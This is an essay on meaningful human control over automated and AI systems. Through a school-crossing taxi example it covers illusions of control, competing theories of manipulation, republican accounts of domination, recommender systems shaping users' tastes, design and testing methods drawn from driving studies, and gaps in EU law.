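The wider conception requires that no one can manipulate people by offering them an illusion of control. At first sight, this clause seems unnecessary. If parents at the school crossing press a dummy button to slow the taxis, nothing changes, so the requirement of a fair opportunity is enough to show that they lack control over the speed.

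But people can have an illusion of control alongside real control. Suppose the residents have a fair vote on the taxis' speed, and the taxis follow the result, but the company lets the residents believe that the vote also settles the route. They do share control over the speed, but the company can still use their false belief to keep them away from the meeting where the council decides the route.

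The clause also matters where people have no control at all. Compare a street with a dummy button and a street with no button. Neither group of parents can slow the taxis, but the parents with the button are worse off. The argument for this can be set out as follows:

1. People who believe they already control something have less reason to demand control over it.
2. When the result is bad, they and others are more likely to blame them for it.
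3. Whoever manipulates them with the illusion makes them serve a purpose they haven't agreed to.
4. Treating people like this wrongs them, unless there is a good enough justification.
5. So manipulating people with an illusion of control wrongs them, over and above any wrong in denying them control.

Parents on the street without a button may petition for control over the taxis, while those with the button think they already have it. The first premise is about what people have reason to do, so it doesn't matter much that dummy settings add little to satisfaction. A parent can be annoyed with the taxis and still see no point in asking for control she thinks she has.

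The second premise also holds when only bystanders have the illusion of control, as when patients blame a doctor who didn't dare to disagree with a NarxCare score. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio observe that legal liability, which should normally encourage doctors to take responsibility for their decisions, discourages them here.

It can be hard to find anyone else to blame. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, compare online manipulation with Iago's scheme in *Othello*. Emilia exposes Iago in the end, but online there is often nobody to expose the manipulator. People who do find out they were manipulated tend to feel confused, powerless or tired, partly because they can't tell who did it.

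The purpose in the third premise might be to reduce complaints. The parents help the company do this by believing that the button works. They haven't agreed to help and couldn't knowingly do so, since the scheme works only while they don't understand it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that using information about people to influence their decisions threatens their autonomy as well as their interests. Similarly, the dummy button could wrong the parents even if the taxis were already as slow as they wanted.

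If lightning has destroyed the wiring, the parents have less reason to complain and may blame themselves, but nobody is using them. The company starts using them if it discovers the fault and leaves it alone because complaints have stopped.

### Careless buttons and kind ones

Whether the company has manipulated the parents depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers dispute. In the most influential account in digital ethics, Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The victim isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it.

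Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is done openly. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she cancels out of guilt. She may know exactly what he is doing. Klenk also imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who doesn't plan to have children. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more ads for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her decision.

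Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, a parent who saw through the dummy button would prevent the company from manipulating her. That requirement puts the burden on victims to be alert, when the company should change. The objection isn't decisive, because we could still condemn the company for trying, as we condemn attempted fraud. The examples of open manipulation are harder to answer.

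On Klenk's account, someone manipulates another person if they aim to make her do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons she has for it. He first called this influence "careless". In *Rethinking Manipulation* he explains that the word misled people, since manipulators often plan with great care. He now calls manipulators indifferent, because revealing reasons isn't why they chose their method.

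A third account, from the philosopher Robert Noggle, treats manipulation as trickery, in which someone intends to give another person a faulty belief, desire or emotion. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) argues that this account misses cases that automation makes easy to create. A company can let software test several designs on its customers and adopt whichever sells most. That design may be manipulative though nobody at the company intended to trick anyone or has even looked at it.

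The accounts give different verdicts on three useless buttons:

| How the button got there | Hidden influence | Trickery | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor forgot to connect it | No | No | No |
| Software chose it because it reduced complaints | Probably not | No | Yes |
| The company wanted to comfort anxious parents | Probably | Yes | Yes |

The contractor's button isn't manipulation on any of these accounts, because the contractor wasn't trying to influence anybody. The software company was careless in another way, because it wanted fewer complaints and didn't care how it got them. The philosopher Marcia Baron similarly holds that people can manipulate others without realising it, as long as they pursue an aim recklessly. For AI systems that write or speak, *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021) also defines manipulation without requiring intent. Its definition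 covers only influence that the system's objective systematically encourages, which excludes mere errors.

Klenk's account seems the best basis for the clause against illusion. Parents who press the software's button have the same false belief, and the company gets the same benefit, as if a manager had planned to mislead them. A rule against only intentional deception would let companies avoid it by not looking at what their software chooses.

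The account may be too broad for other purposes. It seems to include someone who dresses up for a job interview just to make a good impression, which hardly anyone would call manipulation. It also includes parents who get small children to bed by whatever method works. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. But the clause also requires an illusion of control, so it excludes most of these cases. It would even allow a button that does nothing, as long as the label says so.

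The comforting button is the hardest to condemn because the taxis already pass slowly, the company means well, and the parents worry less. But the company could have given the parents a reason to be calm by showing them measurements of the taxis' speed. If the taxis became faster next year, the parents ought to worry, but the button would still calm them. A kind illusion might be justified in an emergency, for example to keep people calm for ten minutes in a stuck lift, but it is much harder to justify as a permanent part of a street.

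### Why it matters that someone could

The clause also rules out the mere power to fake people's control. Suppose the button works, but a manager could secretly disconnect it and face no consequences. Then the definition isn't met, even if no manager ever does so.

The reason for such a demanding condition comes from republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party. Republicans such as the philosopher Philip Pettit think that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, whether or not anyone uses it. They call being subject to such power domination, and they understand freedom as its absence. On the more familiar liberal view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them.

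Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) explain in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency* that Pettit wants people to be safe from interference whether others are "hostile or friendly". Their example is Russia's oligarchs, who can buy football clubs and enormous yachts but depend on the regime's favour. Mikhail Khodorkovsky controlled a sizable share of the country's oil until he got into a power struggle with the government, which imprisoned him for nearly a decade.

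Maas (2025) applies this theory to AI in *Freedom in the Digital Age* and compares control to riding a horse. A rider who lets the horse gallop in the direction she wants is still in control if she could turn it. If she can no longer steer, she doesn't decide where to go, even if the horse happens to go her way. The parents can press the button, but the company decides from day to day whether pressing it will make a difference.

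Someone else's uncontrolled power also makes it hard to plan. Maas gives the example of a wife in a patriarchal society who needs her husband's permission to see her friends. Even if he usually agrees, she can't rely on any plan, because he may change his mind. Similarly, a mother can't sensibly decide to let her son cross the road alone if the button might stop working whenever the company finds it inconvenient.

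The power to create an illusion of control is especially dangerous because the illusion can weaken people's defences against that power. If the company closed the road, everyone would notice and could protest, but if it disconnects the button, parents will go on pressing it. Republican theorists rely heavily on people's ability to contest what the powerful do. Maas's dissertation notes how difficult it was for Facebook users to contest the use of their data for profiling by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, because they didn't know it was happening.

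Critics may reply, perhaps correctly, that a company does nothing wrong merely by being able to do wrong. The clause concerns how secure people's control is, and one can call that control insecure without accusing anyone. But if the company could easily give up this power and chooses to keep it, the residents have a reason to complain even before anyone uses it.

Maas argues that domination is widespread where hospitals, courts and public agencies use AI, and identifies three sources of it. First, the people who develop and deploy a system have superior power to make decisions about it. Second, the systems are often so opaque that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for what they do. Third, social and economic structures give developers more power and make it harder for others to challenge them. People can't avoid the agency that pays their childcare benefits, though they can live without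 Facebook with some inconvenience.

This broad claim leaves open how severe the domination is in a given case. Maas accepts the political theorist Frank Lovett's view that domination comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is to leave, how much power the other party has and how few rules constrain that power. A benefits claimant who can appeal to an independent tribunal is in a much better position than one who doesn't know that software assessed her.

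### No system can exclude all manipulation

Anyone with pliers can disconnect a button, so if "can" covered everything that is physically possible, nobody would ever have had control over any technology.

Republicans face the same problem with governments, since any official might abuse their power, but they don't demand that abuse be impossible. According to Maas's dissertation, Pettit requires that no doorkeeper be able to "close or conceal a door without a cost". When the company hides the route from the residents' vote, it does something close to concealing a door from people who could have used it.

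If the rule required only that abuse be expensive, the residents' control would depend on the company's calculations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disconnecting the button would save the company €200,000 a year and that the fine is €1 million. If inspectors have a 10% chance of catching the company in a given year, the expected fine is €100,000, so cheating pays on average. If the chance is 50%, the expected fine is €500,000 and cheating doesn't pay. But if the saving then rose to €600,000, cheating would pay again and the residents would lose their control.

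It would be better if the company were also accountable to the people affected. For republicans, power stops being arbitrary when the people subject to it control it, directly or indirectly, because only they can say what their interests are. Besides seeing the company fined, the residents would need to be able to challenge it and get the button reconnected. Otherwise, a rich company could pay the fine and keep doing what it wants.

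Checks can also prevent abuse in advance, for example if nobody can disconnect the button without the agreement of an independent body. That body must itself be checked, and so must whoever checks it. An inspector who depends on the company for work might be little better than another dummy button. Having several independent checkers doesn't remove this problem, but it makes abuse harder, because they would all have to fail or collude.

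A workable reading of the clause is that anyone who creates or maintains a serious illusion of control must face a high risk that the people affected will find out in time to restore their real influence. How high the risk must be depends on what is at stake. Control over braking at a school crossing needs more protection than control over the colour of an app. On this reading, people's control can be more or less secure, and a company's good intentions don't make it secure.

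Maas would probably consider this too modest. Maas thinks the main source of domination is an economy in which companies innovate beyond public control, and that checks on individual systems leave it in place. The residents can have a secure button without first transforming the economy. But Maas also points out that large technology companies influence the rules that govern them, and a company that can weaken the inspections it faces can still deceive people.

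### Values that the technology formed

A company that can't fake people's control might still change what they want. Ingrid's steward could do this by filling her house with books praising wheat fields. Suppose Priya dislikes angry posts when she joins a news app. The app's software, which is designed to maximise reading time, shows her slightly more of them each month. After two years she enjoys them, and she turns off the setting that removes them. The setting still works, so her feed would change if she turned it back on, but it is doubtful that she is in control.

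Philosophers of free will have long discussed similar cases. In one by Alfred Mele, a dean wants Beth, a philosopher with many interests, to work as hard as her colleague Ann. He hires brainwashers, who study Ann's values and implant them in Beth while she sleeps. Beth now cares about philosophy above all else and is happy with this when she reflects on it. Mele thinks Ann's devotion is autonomous and Beth's isn't, even though their minds now work alike, because of how each came to have her values.

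Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to make a more radical argument. He imagines four cases in which a man called Plum commits murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning by manipulating his brain directly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his family and community trained him rigorously to reason selfishly. In the fourth, he grew up normally in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything. Pereboom thinks Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either.

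Pereboom's conclusion is about whether people deserve blame, and Priya can share control over her feed without deserving blame for anything. But his sequence of cases still raises a problem. If the app's influence on Priya's taste deprives her of control, we have to explain why the influence of parents, friends and schools doesn't deprive everyone of it.

Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, describes one answer from the philosopher John Christman, that a desire is authentically a person's own if she wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically. This test takes Priya's point of view seriously, but alone it seems too easy to pass, since Beth's brainwashers could also make her approve of her new values. Rubel and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which someone grows up in an insular religious community whose leaders restrict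 information. As an adult, she could leave, but she has absorbed the community's view of what her options are. She can act on her values and may feel no conflict, but they deny that she is fully free.

Fischer and Ravizza require people to make a process their own by taking responsibility for it. This goes further than Christman's test because it also concerns how people came to believe they are responsible. That belief must have formed in an appropriate way, so implanting it in Beth along with her new values wouldn't be enough. She would need time to learn what had happened and see how she now makes decisions. Likewise, Priya can't properly take responsibility for the process behind her choice while she doesn't know about the app's part in it.

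Critics of this requirement can fairly ask what makes a way of forming the belief "appropriate", and Pereboom would say that the same doubts arise about an ordinary upbringing. The requirement also concerns the process that leads to Priya's choices, not her values. She could learn everything about the app, accept responsibility for how she uses it and still have a taste that the company created for profit.

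Klenk's account of manipulation helps distinguish the app from a good teacher. A teacher who changes a student's taste in music points out things worth hearing, while the app repeated whatever kept Priya reading. But this can't be the whole answer, because parents also shape small children's values without revealing reasons. If that disqualified a value for life, hardly anyone would have values of their own. It seems to matter more whether people later get a real chance to examine their values and change them.

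So one can apply the definition of control to how the app changes Priya as well as to her feed. She needs a fair capacity and opportunity to influence those changes, in addition to a setting that responds to what she now wants. In *Human autonomy with AI in the loop*, Catena, Tummolini and Santucci (2025) use Dennett's idea of autonomy as self-control to draw a related contrast. By filtering information, a recommender system can either strengthen people's control over their own decisions or work as a remote control that narrows what they can do.

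Priya would judge the app's influence by values that something else has shaped. Those values don't have to be free of influence, but she needs sources of ideas that the company doesn't control, such as friends and other newspapers. If she finds out how the app chose her posts, spends a month without it and still wants the angry ones, her taste is probably as much her own as most people's is. If the company can keep her from ever finding out, she has less control over her feed than the working setting suggests.

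## Designing for this kind of control and testing for it

Checking that the setting in Priya's news app works would not reveal how the app had changed her taste. No single check covers the whole definition, because the definition concerns what a system does, what people can do about it, how their chances compare and what they believe. Researchers developed most existing methods for the narrower purpose of keeping somebody responsible for what a machine does.

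### Properties that designers can build in

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that designers can work on. In one of their examples, an employer screens job applicants with recorded video interviews. Software scores each applicant by relating facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity. It learned to do this from current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer sets the passing score. Applicants never see their scores, and nobody gets an explanation of them.

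Engineers already specify the conditions in which a system *can* operate, such as types of road and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want them also to define an **explicit moral domain**, the conditions in which it *ought* to operate. People can injure someone with a hammer, for example, but they ought to use it on nails. For the hiring software, the relevant reasons might include the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves.

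The people and the software need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. If the employer thinks teamwork means helping colleagues but the software has learned to reward smiling, the employer will hire the wrong people without knowing why.

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to decide, and should have authority only over decisions they are able to make. A manager who approves all of the software's recommendations without assessing any applicants has the authority to reject them but, in practice, lacks the ability.

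Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. Afterwards, others should be able to trace an outcome back to the decisions behind it, which requires records of choices about design, use and policy.

Each property serves part of the wider conception of control:

| Property | What it serves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
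| Explicit moral domain | Reflection of values | Who decides which values to include |
| Compatible representations | Reflection, and the capacity to understand | How to find out what people wrongly believe |
| Ability and authority | Capacity and opportunity | Whether everyone's chances are fair |
| Links to responsible people | Knowing whom to approach | Whether that person has to respond |

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the properties necessary but not sufficient. A system that completely lacks one of them isn't under meaningful human control, but how much of each is enough depends on the case. They accept that the properties don't stop people from knowingly designing something unethical. They recommend interviews and workshops to find out which values matter. But the employer could run these, train its managers, record every decision and still give applicants very little influence.

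*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) presents a three-layer framework that covers both the software and everyone who can influence it. The core consists of the technology, its user and any remote supervisor. The middle layer includes the designers, the people who train users, and the surroundings in which the technology operates. Government, regulators and society form the outer layer. Control can improve from the inside, as when a driver learns where the car tends to hesitate, or from the outside, through a software update, better training or a new law. Calvert's nine principles include involving many kinds of stakeholders and having backup safeguards in case one fails.

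For the residents of the taxi street, this framework is useful because it shows how a complaint might travel from them to the council, then to the company, and from there into the taxis' software. But it includes the residents only as passers-by whom a taxi may encounter and as members of "society", which Calvert deliberately doesn't analyse in depth. It therefore can't show whether the owners of the largest houses use every opportunity to influence the taxis while their neighbours use none. Calvert also observes that society often exerts pressure only after a trigger, such as something the system has done, so the residents might get a hearing only after an accident.

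The framework covers who can influence a system more fully than whether the system responds. Calvert admits that tracking is the harder condition to capture, because someone has to define and validate the relevant human reasons for each system separately.

### Giving operators grounds to disagree

An operator who is free to overrule a system still needs a way to tell when to do so. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that users often can't check an output independently, so they make bad decisions when the system is wrong. They suggest that designers provide "defeaters", which in the theory of knowledge are pieces of information that take away a person's grounds for believing something.

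An *undercutting* defeater is information that the system is unreliable in a particular case. If NarxCare, the opioid risk score, showed a doctor that a patient's record included her pet's prescriptions, the doctor would have less reason to trust the score but would not have proof that the patient was safe. A *rebutting* defeater is independent information that the output is wrong, such as a specialist's finding that the patient shows no sign of misuse.

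Buijsman and Veluwenkamp advise designers to work out the different ways a system can produce errors and build defeaters for each. They apply this to an algorithm the Dutch tax agency used to classify risks. *Design for operator contestability*, which Veluwenkamp also worked on, presents defeaters as a means of control over autonomous systems. Defeaters would give the person at the fire button the missing basis for wanting one outcome rather than the other.

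However, designers can build warnings only for errors they have thought of. A warning also doesn't help a doctor who believes it but fears losing her licence if she acts on it. *Human-controllable AI* adds a related requirement that when a doctor disputes a diagnosis, the system must let her change it, and the change must take effect.

Defeaters help the operator, but a patient may object to the hospital's priorities rather than the score's accuracy. Calvert reviews a design framework by Alfrink and colleagues that does more to involve the patient. It includes human review on request, by people with authority to change earlier decisions, and tools that let affected people or third parties scrutinise the system.

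Such features can be useless in an organisation that doesn't welcome criticism. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues for looking beyond a system's features to the situations in which people criticise it and the culture of the organisation around it. If staff treat requests for review as a nuisance, patients will soon stop making them.

### What drivers feel and what their cars do

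Early attempts to test for meaningful human control relied heavily on what users said. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalysed 99 interviews with Tesla drivers using a test version of the company's "Full Self-Driving" software. They searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned a driving task, such as braking, near words about safety or trust, and then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted.

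| What the driver felt | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 passages | 13 passages |
| Unsafe | 0 passages | 37 passages |

Drivers who felt unsafe always described a car that had failed to do what they wanted. But in 13 of the 50 passages about such failures, drivers felt safe. Asking drivers only whether they felt safe would have missed these failures.

Not all of these drivers were mistaken. One felt safe because they kept a foot on the accelerator and could quickly override sudden braking, which is real operational control. Another trusted the car's choice of lane without at first seeing why it was faster. The interviews can't establish how often such trust was justified, because the researchers learned about the car's behaviour only from the drivers.

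A study from May 2026 recorded behaviour separately. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. The car drove at a fixed 50 km/h along a country road and overtook slower traffic. The drivers could only steer. Each made one trip without automation and eight with it, four in each of two modes:

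- In *shared control*, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel all the time.
- In *traded control*, the automation steered until the driver pushed the wheel hard enough, then gave way, and gradually took over again after the driver let go.

On every automated trip, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if its sensors had missed him. Drivers had to notice and steer away. After each trip, they rated statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had sufficient control and whether the car understood their intentions. The statements covered three of the four properties. The researchers left out the fourth, the moral domain, because it was the same in both modes. At the end, the drivers wrote about their good and bad experiences.

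Under shared control, drivers reacted faster to the failure, stayed further from a collision and needed less force. They also tended to report more control, although the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory. In their written answers, drivers complained about forces that worked against their intentions and about abrupt takeovers. These reports were consistent with how they drove.

When the researchers compared individual ratings with behaviour, the data confirmed only one of the 15 relationships they had predicted. Another was significant in the opposite direction, with drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reporting more control. Under shared control, drivers reacted faster and gave higher ratings, which does not fit well with the idea that feeling in control made them complacent. George and colleagues suggest that late reactions may require larger corrections, which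 might give drivers a stronger sense of having done something.

The data confirmed the prediction that drivers would feel the car understood them better when the steering wheel resisted them less. But the car followed a recorded path and never adapted to anyone. A manufacturer could therefore raise its scores for mutual understanding by softening the steering, without making the car any more responsive to what drivers want.

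The study had only 24 participants, mostly from a university, and may have been too small to detect many of the other relationships. The researchers present it as a trial of their method and say that feeling in control doesn't show that a person is in control. The study also left out everyone but the driver, including the motorcyclist, who had the most to lose and no way to influence the car.

### Why one measure is not enough

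Testers can't use a questionnaire alone to tell real control from a convincing illusion of it. If parents at two school crossings rate their control at 8 out of 10, the ratings won't show which crossing has a dummy button. Measuring only the taxis' behavior would reveal the dummy button, but not whether anyone believes it works.

The two measures also need to be in the same unit, because a rating of 8 can't be subtracted from a speed. The tester should therefore ask parents how many kilometres per hour they think the button slows a taxi by. Asking how they feel is still useful, since people may stop using a control that makes them feel powerless.

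### What European law requires

Some European rules require something close to parts of the definition. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the text adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

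These rules don't apply yet. The EU amended the act in 2026, and the rules for a listed set of high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Those for AI in certain regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only one had appeared, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment mostly postponed the rules and changed little of substance. Raposo thinks the act demands too much, so a proposal to add further duties would meet resistance.

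The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting job applications as a high-risk use of software. Article 14 would therefore help the manager who signs off on every recommendation, because the software's provider would have to make real oversight possible. It wouldn't give applicants any influence over what the software counts as competence. Residents of the taxi street would benefit even less, because the EU regulates cars mainly through separate vehicle safety law, to which Article 14 doesn't directly apply.

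Article 5 bans certain AI practices and has applied since 2 February 2025. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the technique leads them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have, and that decision causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A dummy setting that only keeps users from complaining would probably be legal under this article, but a dummy button that persuaded a mother to let her son cross in front of a fast taxi might not be, if an AI system produced the deception.

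Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied since February 2024, forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It applies even without significant harm. This is the closest match to the clause against illusions of control. A social network that offered a "less outrage" setting that did nothing would be a natural target. But the article doesn't apply to small companies or to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. It also doesn't cover a hospital whose doctors only appear to have the final say.

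None of these three articles covers the following parts of the definition:

- **Reflection.** A system's behaviour doesn't have to vary with the values of the people it affects.
- **Fair chances.** The people affected don't need an equal or even an adequate opportunity to influence the system. Data protection law comes closer for some decisions made entirely by machine, since its 2016 text lets people ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. But this concerns decisions about one person, not the design of the system.
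- **The power to manipulate.** The bans apply to what companies do. A company that could secretly disconnect a control, but hasn't, breaks neither of them.

Calvert thinks meaningful human control could guide lawmakers as they refine such rules. The first two gaps would be hard to close with a general law, because what counts as a fair say differs between a news feed and a hospital. The third seems easier to close, since regulators already inspect companies that have done nothing wrong.

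### A test for one system

Suppose a taxi company lets the residents of each street choose a priority for the coming week, either "calm street" or "quick trips". It says that its taxis will drive at 20 km/h in calm weeks and 30 km/h in quick ones. A tester could check the arrangement on two streets, one rich and one poor, as follows:

1. **Vary the stated value.** With the residents' agreement, toss a coin each week for ten weeks to decide which priority each street submits. The coin prevents holidays or snow from lining up with one of the choices. The company shouldn't know that a test is under way, or it could make the form work only while someone is watching.
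2. **Observe the behaviour.** Measure the taxis' speed on both streets.
3. **Ask people what they believe.** Ask a random sample of residents, including those who have never used the form, how much difference the choice makes to the speed.
4. **Compare the groups.** Work out the results for each street separately.

George and colleagues recommend starting from a situation where the person's reasons and the automation are likely to conflict. For the taxis, that means including the rush hour, when slow driving costs the company money, because at quiet times the taxis might suit the residents by coincidence.

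The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Rich street | Poor street |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed in "quick trips" weeks | 30 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Average speed in "calm street" weeks | 20 km/h | 28 km/h |
| Measured effect of the choice | 10 km/h | 2 km/h |
| Effect that residents expect | 10 km/h | 10 km/h |
| Felt control, from 1 to 10 | 8 | 8 |

The choice changes the speed as promised on the rich street but hardly at all on the poor one, where people overestimate their influence by 8 km/h. Perhaps the company uses the poor street as a shortcut when the main road is busy. The questionnaire alone reveals no problem on either street, and the average change across both, 6 km/h, looks like a moderate success.

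The tester should then find out why some residents never used the form. Some may be happy to leave the choice to their neighbours, but others may not have heard of the form or may be unable to read it. It also matters who chose the two options, as it did in the company's workshop.

Finally, the tester can hold a drill. The residents agree in advance that an independent technician may disconnect the form for a week at some point in the year, while keeping the taxis at a safe speed. If neither the residents nor the inspectors notice, the company could probably do the same in secret. The people on the rich street would then lack secure control too, even though their form has worked every week so far.
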